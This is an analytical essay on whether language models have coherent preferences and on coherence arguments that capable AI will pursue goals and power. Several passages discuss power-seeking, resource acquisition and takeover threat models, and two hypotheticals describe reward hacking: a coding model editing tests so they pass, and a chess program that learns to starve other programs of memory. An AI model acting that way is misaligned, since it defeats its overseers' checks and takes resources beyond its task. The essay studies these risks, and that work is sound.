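The paper's first author replied that the original wording was deliberate. The prompt asked about states of the world relative to a baseline, and an option that spells out the deaths describes a different state, so its utility may differ. The author also agreed that the models don't have a single utility function, because letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1.

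This reply splits one outcome into two, much as Maurice did with staying at home, and it may be right about what the sentences mean. But if it is, the tenfold ratio measures how GPT-4o weighs pieces of news against each other. It doesn't predict whom GPT-4o would save if it had to choose, and the figure was alarming because it seemed to predict that.

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes affected the utilities. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels on the options, rephrased the question and embedded it in long software logs. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. However, a correlation over many outcomes mostly reflects the large gaps between very good and very bad ones, so the much smaller gaps between nationalities could change substantially without lowering it much.

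Other experiments have found much larger effects of wording. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), a logically equivalent change to the prompt raised the share of responses choosing one option from 4.3 to 68.8 percent. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same safe option as lives saved or as lives lost, as Tversky and Kahneman did with people. Each model answered both without extra information and after a chance to open up to two, three or four information cards. With cards available, the wording still swayed the choice in 10 of 18 combinations of model and card limit, and the effect was clearly small in only 2. None of these were reasoning models, which are largely insensitive to such wording according to another study cited in that paper. That would fit the first author's remark about the exchange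 rates, and it suggests that researchers should measure weights again after letting a model think.

### Always answering "A"

The order of the options also affected the answers. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever prize was listed as option A. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how indifference shows up when a model has to pick one option. Their evidence is that GPT-4o chose the money in both orders at $10,000 and the car in both orders at $1,000, so position decided the answer only when the two prizes were close in value.

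They therefore average over both orders, which turns "always A" into an even split. Across a wide range of models, this made the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same thing with "B".)

The argument is persuasive, but the answers also fit an agent that likes the letter A. Let the car be worth $c$ dollars to it and being option A worth $b$ dollars. The three pairs of answers require

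$$|c-3000|<b,\qquad 10000-c>b,\qquad c-1000>b$$

Adding the last two gives $b<4500$. For example, a car worth $3,500 and a letter worth $1,000 would produce all six answers. A taste for the letter also matters only when the prizes are close, so these choices can't distinguish it from indifference. Allowing "no preference" as a third answer might distinguish them.

Averaging over the orders means deciding that position isn't part of the outcome. This is sensible, and it is the opposite of the decision that let us describe the delivery program as maximizing a utility function. But the averaged utilities no longer show how often position determined the choice, so researchers should report that separately.

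### One ranking or several

A fitted utility function treats inconsistent answers as noise around one ranking. If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, this assumption limits how strong the preferences can be. Suppose $i$ beats $j$ at least half the time, and $j$ beats $k$ at least half the time. Then

$$p_{ik}\ge\max(p_{ij},\,p_{jk})$$

This condition is called *strong stochastic transitivity*. It holds because the utility gap between $i$ and $k$ is the sum of the two smaller gaps, and the same noise reverses the preference less often when the gap is larger. In a Bradley–Terry model where both smaller gaps are 1, $i$ beats $j$ 73 percent of the time, $j$ beats $k$ equally often, and $i$ beats $k$ 88 percent of the time.

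*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this condition on seven open-weight models. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks, judging which joke was funnier, which of two people to sacrifice to a runaway car, which city had more inhabitants, and which isotope had the longer half-life. Every pair appeared in four wordings and both orders, with the options labeled by random letters.

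To measure violations, Chawla and colleagues ranked the items by how often each won, then calculated how far $p_{ik}$ fell short of the larger of the other two probabilities, on average. They compared this with simulated choosers that have one ranking and whose chance of preferring one item to another depends only on how far apart the two are. The models' shortfall was larger for nearly every combination of model and task, so the violations are statistically clear, but some are tiny. Within a single wording and order, the typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, to 9 points, for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas.

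Fixing the order in which options are shown doesn't remove the effect of order. Suppose options A, B and C have utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, the option shown first gets a bonus of 0.7, and the earlier letter always comes first. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The main test removes such a bonus by averaging over both orders, but it also mixes the four wordings. The stricter tests fix both the wording and the order. A model whose utilities depend on the wording, and which also favors the first option, could therefore fail both kinds of test. Testing each wording separately while averaging over both orders would avoid both problems.

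The results don't refute the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted either, because it allows some outcomes to have noisier utilities than others. Suppose three outcomes have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 2, 0.5 and 0.5. The first beats the second 69 percent of the time, and the second beats the third 92 percent of the time, but the first beats the third only 83 percent of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that last figure to be at least 92 percent, so these choices violate it even though the outcomes have a single ranking by mean utility.

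Unequal noise can't produce a genuine cycle of majority choices, and Chawla and colleagues give an example of one. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Their explanation is that a model has several consistent rankings and draws one at random each time it answers. This can produce circular preferences for the same reason that majority voting can. If a model uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB each a third of the time, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time.

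Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of up to five rankings, with an added chance that the model answers at random, then predicted the results for pairs left out of the fitting. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and the half-lives.

Different rankings don't necessarily reflect different goals. The method also finds several rankings of American cities by population, where there is only one right answer. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third out of 50 in two rankings that it used 41 percent of the time in total, and 41st in its most common one. Denver's true place is 19th. Chawla and colleagues rightly describe this as confusion. They think the rankings in the car dilemmas reflect different values, but the method itself can't distinguish values from confusion.

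The mixture also leaves some inconsistency unexplained. In nine of the 28 model-task combinations, the fit settled on roughly one ranking, although the data violated strong stochastic transitivity. For example, Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking that protects children and pregnant women on the car dilemmas, but its excess shortfall there was about 3 percentage points. Correlated noise is one possible cause, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate it from multiple rankings.

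If they are right, an average tradeoff weight may describe none of a model's answers. Suppose the delivery program uses $w=0.2$ half the time and $w=0.8$ the other half. Its average weight is 0.5, which would make it indifferent between (5, 2) and (2, 5). In fact it clearly prefers one of them every time, and which one it prefers depends on the weight it is using.

### The same preference in another kind of question

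So far, each set of weights has come from one kind of question. A stricter test is to ask about the same preference in two ways. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, where six models estimated how a described user would value flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay at most $300 for a flight that costs $250 and at most $400 for another that costs $280. The user would gain $50 from the first and $120 from the second, so the second could become $70 more expensive before the user was indifferent. Ford and colleagues asked for that price increase directly. If the model's average estimate of it is $20, no assignment of dollar values to the flights fits all three estimates.

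The test allows each item to have any value, without assuming anything about how that value depends on the item's features. A test this permissive would normally be impossible to fail, but this one can be failed because both kinds of question use dollars and refer to the same flights. The test's only substantive assumption is that adding a dollar to the price always lowers an offer's value by a dollar. The models failed by large margins, mainly because their answers to the two kinds of question disagreed. The judgments concerned a user's preferences, so the result is little evidence about the models' own goals, but it shows that a model's answers to one kind of question can't be relied on to fit its answers to another.

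Results from games are similar. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares weights fitted to standard one-shot questions with weights fitted to strategic games. One weight was high for every model in the questions and much lower in the games. The weight on inequality was close to zero in both, but the paper warns that different preferences can favor the same action. The agreement is therefore informative only if a different weight on inequality would have changed the models' choices in the games.

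In *What Do LLMs Want?* (2026), by Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, the description of the task made the difference. They had open-weight models divide a sum of money between themselves and another party. Most models split it about evenly. The usual explanation is that each dollar by which one's own share exceeds the other's carries a penalty $\beta$. Giving away a dollar costs a dollar and narrows the gap by two, so it is worth doing only if

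$$2\beta>1$$

An even split therefore implies only that $\beta$ is at least 1/2, so it could be 0.6 or 6. When Cook and colleagues disguised the task, for example as a currency exchange, the models tended to keep more for themselves. In a simulated job search, where a model had to accept an offer or wait for a better one, its choices were harder to rationalize with any stable preferences.

If sharing money and exchanging currency count as different outcomes, a fair-minded agent may treat them differently, as people do. The weight then belongs to the combination of an agent and a kind of task, so measuring it in one kind of task isn't enough to predict the agent's behavior in another.

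### Rewards that don't motivate

If a fitted utility function describes what a model wants, the model should presumably work harder for outcomes the function ranks highly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2.

They first repeated the forced-choice method with outcomes in four areas: saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals of various species, and political policies. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4 percent of the held-out choices, and at least 88.9 percent for every model and area. This confirms that such choices follow a consistent ranking in newer models too.

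The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. For these comparisons, each model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the entries without knowing which was which. In the other comparisons, Zhou and Ackerman changed a different part of the prompt.

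| What differed between the two prompts | Which entry the figure is for | Share of wins, without ties | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome that winning would fund | The preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| A direct appeal to make an effort | The entry with the appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" or merely "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| A harmful outcome or none | The harmful outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

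Offering a preferred outcome made no detectable difference overall or in any of the 28 combinations of model and writing task. The appeal for effort worked in 25 of them, so the judges could recognize better writing and the models could produce it.

Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations. Larger differences in utility did not produce more wins, as they should have if the differences had simply been too small. The models could also have done better, because entries written with an appeal for effort easily beat those written with an ordinary prompt. Entries written for preferred outcomes did no better than the ordinary ones. Letting the models reason first made no difference on the essay task, the only one where Zhou and Ackerman tried it.

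So a ranking can predict nearly all of a model's forced choices yet have no visible effect on how well it writes. This is strong evidence against treating the fitted utilities as general-purpose desires, since a person who would do anything to save 1,000 lives would presumably put more care into an essay that could save them.

It is weaker evidence that the models have no goals. A model whose goal is to do what the user asks would behave in much the same way. Appealing for effort or telling the model to write like a world-class essayist changes what the user is asking for, but a sponsor's donation doesn't. Such a model might write equally well for any acceptable cause, which is what most users would want.

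The harmful outcomes did make the writing worse, so the models evidently took some notice of what winning would bring. Zhou and Ackerman chose outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the effect may come from that training rather than from a general tendency to weigh consequences. In three of the four areas, even the low-ranking outcomes saved lives, so the main experiment mostly compared good causes with better ones. A fairer test would pair outcomes that a model likes with outcomes it dislikes, without triggering a refusal. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the most capable models available, which they accept might behave differently.

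Preferences may still carry over to some kinds of behavior. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues, also from 2026, in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Giving donation advice is fairly close to answering a forced choice, because the model again has to favor one option over another. Writing a better essay is less like a forced choice, and the fitted utilities so far don't predict it.

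## What coherence arguments assume about outcomes

Zhou and Ackerman's models wrote no better for causes they ranked highly than for those they ranked low. Many AI safety researchers still expect more capable systems to pursue their preferred outcomes persistently, and some rely on a three-premise argument associated with Yudkowsky.

1. Strong optimization removes dominated strategies. (A strategy is dominated if another available one never does worse, by the agent's own preferences, and sometimes does better.)
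2. An agent without dominated strategies looks like an expected utility maximizer.
3. Expected utility maximizers pursue goals, and therefore also resources, which help with almost any goal.

If all three are true, a sufficiently capable AI system will pursue goals and resources, including resources that people need.

Researchers call this reasoning a coherence argument. The usual case for premise 1 is that if people could spot a self-defeating pattern in a much smarter agent's behavior, the agent could spot it too, and would fix it if that was worth the trouble. Yudkowsky defended premise 2 in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Premise 3 draws heavily on Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems with goals would, among other things, protect those goals from modification.

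Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out a similar argument and rejects premise 2 because none of the theorems people cite for it states it. A commenter replied that one could just as well deny that there are impossibility theorems about voting, since those also rest on disputable assumptions. Shah's objection would stand even if premise 2 were a theorem.

### Three fruits and a penny

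The standard example of a dominated strategy is the money pump. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces, quinces to apples, and any fruit to nothing. Suppose it starts with an apple and a dollar, and each trade costs a penny.

| The agent gives up | It gets | Why it accepts | Money left |
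|---|---|---|---|
| Apple and a penny | Quince | It prefers quinces to apples | 99¢ |
| Quince and a penny | Pear | It prefers pears to quinces | 98¢ |
| Pear and a penny | Apple | It prefers apples to pears | 97¢ |

After 33 rounds, the agent has its apple and one cent. If it had refused every trade, it would have the same apple and 99 cents more. It wants the money because money buys fruit.

The agent can stop the losses by ranking the fruits. Yudkowsky gives the example of pizza toppings. There are six ways to rank three toppings, and an agent with any of these rankings won't pay for a series of trades that returns it to the topping it started with. So the need to avoid the pump doesn't determine which topping an agent should prefer.

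As with Ngo's round trip, this assumes that the path doesn't matter. An agent that enjoys trading may find three trades worth three cents. We can't tell whether a strategy is dominated until we know what the agent's preferences are about, so premise 1 depends on the choice of outcomes as much as premise 2 does.

A reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay noted that coherence theorems implicitly assume resources. For example, an observer who sees an agent pay pennies to swap a quince for a pear can infer that it prefers pears only if it would rather keep its pennies. For a bacterium looking for food, the resource might be energy. The prediction that bacteria don't waste energy has content because it could be false. Shah agreed that such assumptions are often easy to make for a particular system, and objected only to arguing about AI in general without stating them.

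### Shah's objection and concessions

If a utility function can range over whole histories, the 0-or-1 construction fits every policy, so premise 2 excludes no behavior. Premise 3 then can't be true of every maximizer, because plenty of behavior is harmless. Shah's examples include the twitching robot and an agent that always picks the option labeled "A". The second agent could even be intelligent in a sense, if it predicted the future accurately but never used its predictions to choose.

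Shah makes a similar point about the fear that a slightly wrong utility function would lead to catastrophe. Suppose the function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and its designer mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe. The worst result of this error is a stubbed toe. Slight errors are dangerous when they concern something broad, such as whether people care that their experiences are real. Only a small and special class of utility functions is built from such broad concepts.

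In a later comment, Shah imagined a world without chance, in which an AI could predict everything. AI would presumably still be dangerous there, but the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem would reduce to little more than the requirement that preferences be transitive. Shah argued that it would be very strange if transitivity alone implied that AI will take over the world.

Shah concedes a great deal. People probably will build goal-directed systems. An agent that contains an explicit utility function will usually behave as if it has a goal, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple. And in the discussion under AI Impacts' essay, Shah accepted that the argument works for an agent that we already assume cares about reasonably simple things. What Shah still denies is that intelligence or coherence alone shows that an agent cares about anything. (Shah's title used to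 say that coherence arguments "do not imply" goal-directed behavior. It now says "do not entail", since many readers took "imply" to mean "make likely".)

Some readers thought Shah was refuting a claim nobody had made. One reviewer read Yudkowsky as saying only that if an agent has goals, expected utility is the right way to model it. Shah answered that people came away believing the claim he was refuting, whatever Yudkowsky intended. One of Yudkowsky's talks assumes that the AI is programmed with "objects of concern", but a listener could easily miss that this assumption supplies the goals.

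*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, by another reader, tries to reconnect premises 2 and 3. It ties goal-directedness to prediction, much as Dennett did, and adds that most systems best predicted as maximizers will seek computing power and try to survive. Shah replied that this proves too much, since many people's best model of their laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, and they needn't worry that it will take over the world. Shah also noted that the comment argues from goal-directedness rather than utility maximization, as Shah had wanted people to do.

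### Training that grades results

Yudkowsky replied years later in a comment on Shah's post that the objection misunderstands how the argument works. In almost any reinforcement learning environment, rewards depend on later outcomes, so a strategy that goes in circles earns less reward. Evolution selects organisms in a similar way, which is why animals mostly behave as if their desires were ranked. An AI could have an enormous preference for histories that contain circular trades, but training would eliminate it. Yudkowsky also cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and argued that AIs with such arbitrary preferences would have been too incoherent to escape containment.

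Yudkowsky uses "outcomes" to mean later states of the world, or *results*, rather than anything a utility function could score. Whether training removes circular trades depends on whether the agent is graded on results. We can see this by grading the fruit trader in two ways.

| The agent's policy | Grade for what it holds at the end | Grade for accepting offers |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses all three trades | An apple and $1.00 | 0 |
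| Accepts all three trades | An apple and $0.97 | 3 |

An agent graded on results learns to stop trading, while one graded on conduct learns to trade in circles. The second agent is also coherent, but its preferences are about its conduct. Yudkowsky is therefore right about training that grades results, but the reason is the grading rather than any theorem.

Another commenter in the thread made this explicit by dividing the argument into two parts. The first is that results are what matter to the agent, for a reason yet to be given. The second is that a highly competent agent of this kind will seek power and resources. On this reading, Shah's point is that the argument needs both parts. Yudkowsky's comment gives a reason for the first, which is that developers train AI systems on results. The commenter accepted that reason and expects powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about results.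 But Yudkowsky had tended to assume the first part in his earlier writing without arguing for it. The commenter thinks there may be room to build AI that also cares about other things, because no theorem guarantees the first part.

There are other reasons a system might care only about results. Competition between developers might favor such systems, or someone careless might build one. Some have also suggested that being useful is enough, because a system that completes a task despite a wide range of obstacles has to respond to whichever obstacles arise. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* simply assumes that only final states have value, which is why some policies are not optimal for any nontrivial values.

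### A class that likes funny prices

To show that the first part matters, the commenter imagined high-school students playing a stock market game with pretend money. The students want the ticker to show their favorite numbers, such as 67 or 666, and don't care how much money they end up with. The market is full of easy profits that nobody takes, so the class is very incoherent in terms of money.

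Another participant answered that these students will soon run out of money, and that students who trade coherently will dominate the market, even if nobody in it values coherence. Suppose a student starts with $1,000 and keeps buying a $50 share for $67 to make the ticker show 67, then selling it for $50. Each round costs $17, so after 55 rounds the student has $65 left and can't afford another.

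This is a good answer if someone in the class wants money and students who run out of it lose their influence. If all the students want funny prices, the money only moves around the class, and whoever receives it spends it the same way. No one drops out either if the teacher gives everyone another $1,000 each morning. In AI development, developers largely play the teacher's part, since they decide which systems to keep. The commenter therefore replied that the question in dispute is whether AI systems will care almost only about results.

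The two also disagreed about whether Yudkowsky's later reply is a coherence argument. One uses the term broadly enough to include it, while the other thinks a forecast of how developers will train AI is a different kind of claim. The name matters less than whether facts about training support the forecast.

### Coherence as a force

Katja Grace's reply to Shah, in the AI Impacts essay, depends less on training. She accepts that a coherent agent could in principle do anything, but argues that coherence can still make some behavior more likely. She also points out that an agent can be incoherent even if an observer can write down a utility function for its behavior. Its actual preferences may conflict, which gives it a reason to change.

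In her example, an assistant program buys you a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. You now pay a dollar a week more than at the start, can't go during the day, and have a right to classes you can't attend. An observer could say the program likes this exact sequence. But suppose it really wants you to have a gym membership, a better membership, and more money, and weighs these differently each time it compares them. Then its policy wastes money it wants you to have. If it can notice this and change, it will behave differently.

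Grace compares this to two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy just sitting there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but we can expect the second couple to drive off once the argument is over.

She thinks such reforms usually change an agent as little as possible. Consider an agent that sometimes pays 15 blue balls for a red one and sometimes sells a red one for 10. It loses 5 blue balls each time it does both. It will more likely settle on a price of about 12 than start to value that exact series of trades. Since it no longer loses balls this way, it will also get more of what it wants and so look more goal-directed.

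An agent that values red balls at $15 on Tuesdays and $10 on other days is already coherent, so coherence arguments give it no reason to change. Its owner may still want to change it. If the owner would refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and the agent pays $15 because it is Tuesday, the two together could have done better.

According to AI Impacts, an agent can reform itself only if it can detect the inconsistency and alter its preferences, and the likely losses are large enough to make this a priority. The agent must also treat the loss as a reason to change. The fruit trader could instead conclude that losing three cents is good, because the loss consists of three trades that were each good.

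Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the force is. Hundreds of thousands of years of evolution haven't stopped people from making the Allais choices. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), argue that there is little evidence that incoherence harms people much, or that people fail to learn to avoid it when it does. If so, the force is weak for most everyday inconsistencies and stronger for harmful ones. Arkes and colleagues add that well-adapted rules of behavior can imply incoherence, so an agent that removes every inconsistency may lose something useful.

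Ngo objects that nobody knows what it means for a real agent to have the preferences that Grace describes. He compares expected utility to health points in video games, where a character dies when its points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die from enough damage, but a doctor who tried to build the artificial liver with the most health points would learn nothing about how livers work. Grace tentatively identifies preferences by their tendency to produce certain outcomes across many circumstances. Ngo thinks this defines them by behavior again, which brings back Shah's problem.

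Daniel Kokotajlo replied that proving doctors should allocate care by something like health points would be a great advance, even without a definition of "damage". Ngo agreed that this might help doctors decide whom to treat first, but not how to treat them. By the same reasoning, a utility function could help economists or forecasters but be of little help to an engineer building an AI system.

Shah mostly agreed with Grace in the end. Grace distinguished between weakly having goals (being drawn toward something at least some of the time) and strongly having them (pursuing results consistently and effectively). Shah accepted that coherence could push an agent from weakly to strongly having goals, but thought the argument was weak at the earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals at all. An expert system that became superintelligent might not care about anything, and Shah thought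 it questionable at best whether the language model GPT-3 did. Both agreed that coherence probably exerts no pressure on a system with no goals, and that nobody knows how strong the pressure is on other systems.

### What training rewards

A system's goals depend a good deal on its training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the result of a model's work, for example by running tests on its code. If a task takes hundreds of steps and the grade depends only on the final result, training favors any behavior that produces a passing result. Such a grade is close to a utility function over final states. Other training grades conduct, for instance when a rater compares two answers for tone or checks whether the model asked permission before deleting a file. Developers commonly use both kinds of training, after a long first stage in which the model learns to predict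 text written mostly by people.

*Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026) begins with the interviewer's surprise that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become so capable while still behaving in a friendly and correctable way. It also discusses the idea that training on checkable results adds only a "thin layer" of consequentialism, or concern with results, to a language model. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) gives the argument for this idea. It attributes the competence of today's language models largely to imitation, and the competence of brains entirely to reinforcement learning. If future AI systems learn more like brains do, the good behavior of current models is weak evidence of how those systems will behave.

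*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) predicts that superintelligent AI will lie, cheat and steal whenever this serves its ends, unless someone invents a way to prevent it. An imaginary optimist objects that neither people nor language models are like that, and that there is no concrete evidence for the prediction. Defenders can answer that an unusual reward function keeps most people from being ruthless, and that nobody yet knows how to write one like it for an AI.

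These arguments are about how learning algorithms work, and they mostly don't provide the evidence the optimist asked for. People also disagree about who holds the strong version. *Foom & Doom 2* describes Yudkowsky as expecting superintelligent AI to act as a pure consequentialist by default, but a commenter objected that this description loses an important subtlety in what Yudkowsky wrote.

The experiments from earlier sections give mixed support. The Sokoban network's plans are good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a system that works toward a result, at least within one puzzle. The language model that went for useless keys and Zhou and Ackerman's essay writers are weaker evidence. Xu and Rivera's comparison of sparse and frequent feedback comes closest to the question but doesn't test it. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one on results and one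 on conduct, and see which works toward the result in situations new to both.

Training on results also doesn't determine a system's goals. Suppose one programming model's goal is to do what the user asked, and another's is to make the tests pass. They get the same grades as long as both have to fix the code to pass the tests. If editing the tests is easier and the grader checks only whether they pass, the second model scores higher and training pushes toward it, as Yudkowsky would expect. If the grader also checks for edited tests and penalizes them heavily, the first model scores higher. Which goal training favors depends on how much of the model's conduct the grader checks and how heavily that conduct counts toward the grade.

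Grading a system on its results can even reward it for acquiring resources that it has no concept of. A commenter on Shah's post observed that chess programs had become superhuman without ever shutting down other programs to get more computing power. Another commenter imagined a case where one would. A chess program that learns to explore many moves early in a game may use up the computer's memory. The operating system then sometimes shuts down other programs, which frees memory for the chess program to search more deeply and win more often. Training would reinforce the early exploration, even though the program has no information about anything but chess.

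A preference can also concern the whole course of events rather than the final result or the agent's own conduct. An AI that wants a certain person to end up with power might lock that person somewhere safe, gather as much power as possible, and hand it over later. An AI that wants the person to keep power the whole time can't do this. This preference over histories is coherent, and it is a much more appealing exception to the argument than a robot that twitches, though it is unclear whether ordinary training would produce it.

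### Power and random goals

We can test premise 3 separately by asking whether maximizers would seek power if we knew nothing about their goals. Tarsney (2025) does this in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assuming that an agent maximizes expected utility despite being skeptical that coherence arguments establish this. The agent makes a series of choices that ends in one of at least three final outcomes, and its utility function over those outcomes is drawn at random. Tarsney requires only that the draw treats all outcomes alike, rules out no range of utility functions, and has zero probability of producing an agent that values all outcomes equally. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over final outcomes.

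Suppose one path leads to outcome A and another leads to a choice between A and B. An agent that prefers B takes the second path. An agent that prefers A can get it either way, so it tosses a coin. If the agent is never exactly indifferent between A and B, the probability that it takes the second path is

$$\frac12+\frac12\times\frac12=\frac34$$

If the second path offers ten outcomes, including A, the probability rises to 95 percent. Tarsney proves that, in general, a random agent is more likely to take a path that offers every lottery the other path does, plus some more. If that path expands the agent's possibilities in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent takes it with probability 1 and will even accept a small risk to reach it.

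Survival fits the rule, because an agent that is still running can usually do nothing and get the outcome that would have happened without it. Free information fits too, since an agent can always ignore it.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and in those cases the rule often doesn't determine which option to choose. For example, suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and has two options. The first lets it eliminate one outcome and gives the other three equal chances. The second lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2 and gives the others a chance of 1/6 each.

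| The agent's utilities | Eliminate one outcome | Favor one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for one outcome, 1 for the rest | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1 for one outcome, 0 for the rest | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that dislikes only one outcome wants the power to avoid it, while one that likes only a single outcome wants the power to bring it about. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all situations by power can predict what random agents will choose without more information about their goals.

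The prediction is firmer for *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, which no maximizer would rank below anything else. An AI system with a real chance of coming close to absolute power would therefore usually have an incentive to seek it. The result predicts much less in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things the agent wants. Tarsney also notes that absolute power is arguably impossible if outcomes are described in enough detail, because nobody could choose the position of every atom.

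Tarsney assumes that agents care about final outcomes. The twitching robot cares only about its moves, so it values all final outcomes equally, and Tarsney assigns such agents a probability of zero. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine whether an AI system will care about final outcomes.

The choice of outcomes can reverse the prediction. For example, an agent might face two doors. Behind the left door are five buttons that all turn a lamp red. Behind the right door are two buttons, one for red and one for green. If the outcome is the color of the lamp, the right door gives the agent more power. If the outcome is the whole history, there are seven possible outcomes, each equally likely to be the agent's favorite, and the agent will probably choose the left door because five of them are behind it.

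| What counts as an outcome | Outcomes behind the left door | Outcomes behind the right door | Chance that a random agent goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The color of the lamp | 1 | 2 | 3/4 |
| The door and the button pressed | 5 | 2 | 2/7 |

Tarsney considers agents with preferences about their own actions and suggests that they might still lean toward power on balance, since a random agent is as likely to be attracted to power-seeking as averse to it. The example of the two doors shows that this depends on which actions we distinguish. With histories as outcomes, a random agent favors the door with more buttons, even though all the buttons do the same thing to the lamp. Developers don't draw goals at random from either list, and Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

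## Whether an agent with several objectives must act on one scalar

Tarsney's random agents rank all final outcomes by a single number. But an agent may have several objectives, like the delivery program that weighs speed against safety. The claim that such an agent must act on one scalar can mean either that it maximizes a weighted sum of its objectives or only that it maximizes some function of them.

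Suppose an agent can score (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4) on two objectives, and it picks (4, 4). If neither weight is negative and at least one is positive, then

$$\max(10w_1,\,10w_2)\ge 5w_1+5w_2>4w_1+4w_2$$

so one of the lopsided options always has a higher weighted sum than (4, 4). But a function that gives each option the smaller of its two scores assigns them 0, 0 and 4. The choice therefore refutes the claim about weighted sums but not the claim about functions in general.

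The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't require a weighted sum either. To get one, we have to add that the agent cares only about its average score on each objective. A coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10) then has to be exactly as good as (5, 5) for certain, which means

$$\tfrac12u(10,0)+\tfrac12u(0,10)=u(5,5)$$

Suppose an agent's utility is the smaller of its food and water scores, measured in days' supply. A coin flip between ten days' food and ten days' water is then worth 0, while a coin flip between ten days of both and nothing is worth 5, even though the odds for food and for water are the same in each. If we require any two gambles that match in this way to be worth the same, only weighted sums of the scores are left, up to an added constant. Someone who needs both food and water has good reason to reject this requirement, because the first coin flip always leaves them without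 one of the two.

### Neither better, worse nor equal

The weaker claim, that the agent maximizes some function of its objectives, can also be false. An agent might prefer one option to another only if the first is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. Given the options A = (5, 2), A− = (4, 2) and B = (2, 5), this agent prefers A to A− but doesn't rank B against either, so its preferences are incomplete.

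Philosophers say that this agent has a *preferential gap* between A and B, which differs from indifference. If A and B were equally good, B would be better than A−, which is A with a point taken away. But this agent doesn't rank A− against B either. Thornley's example is a person who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still can't when somebody adds a dollar to the egg. Gustafsson points out in *Money-Pump Arguments* that the distinction would hardly matter in practice without this resistance to small changes.

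No single function of the scores represents these preferences. If having no preference means having equal utility, then A and B have equal utility, and so do B and A−. A and A− must then have equal utility too, but the agent prefers A to A−.

*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) notes that people have often defended completeness by saying that everyone makes a choice in the end, although in 1954 Leonard Savage was already discussing how hard it is to tell indifference from incompleteness. Thornley thinks the defense fails because an agent can pick arbitrarily between two options it hasn't ranked, even as equal. If the agent still doesn't pick one of them every time after a slight improvement to that option, that suggests a gap in its preferences rather than indifference.

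People seem to recognize hard choices when they face them. According to *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), they can tell hard choices from ties and often resolve hard choices by deliberating, whereas the AI agents of the time couldn't even identify them.

### Trading A for B and B for A−

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes series of choices that serve a person badly even though each choice looks fine on its own. An agent with a preferential gap can easily choose this way. Suppose it has A, and someone offers B in exchange. The agent has no preference against the swap, so it may accept. The same person then offers A− in exchange for B, and the agent may accept again. It now has (4, 2), when it could have kept (5, 2).

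In the cyclic money pump, the agent prefers to make every trade, but here it can refuse either trade without going against any preference. Thornley therefore proposes that such agents never take an option worse than one they have already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has traded A for B refuses A− and keeps B.

Thornley also argues that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy would make the agent act against its preferences only if it ruled out Y for being worse than X, and Z were worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and an agent that foresaw this would not have turned X down.

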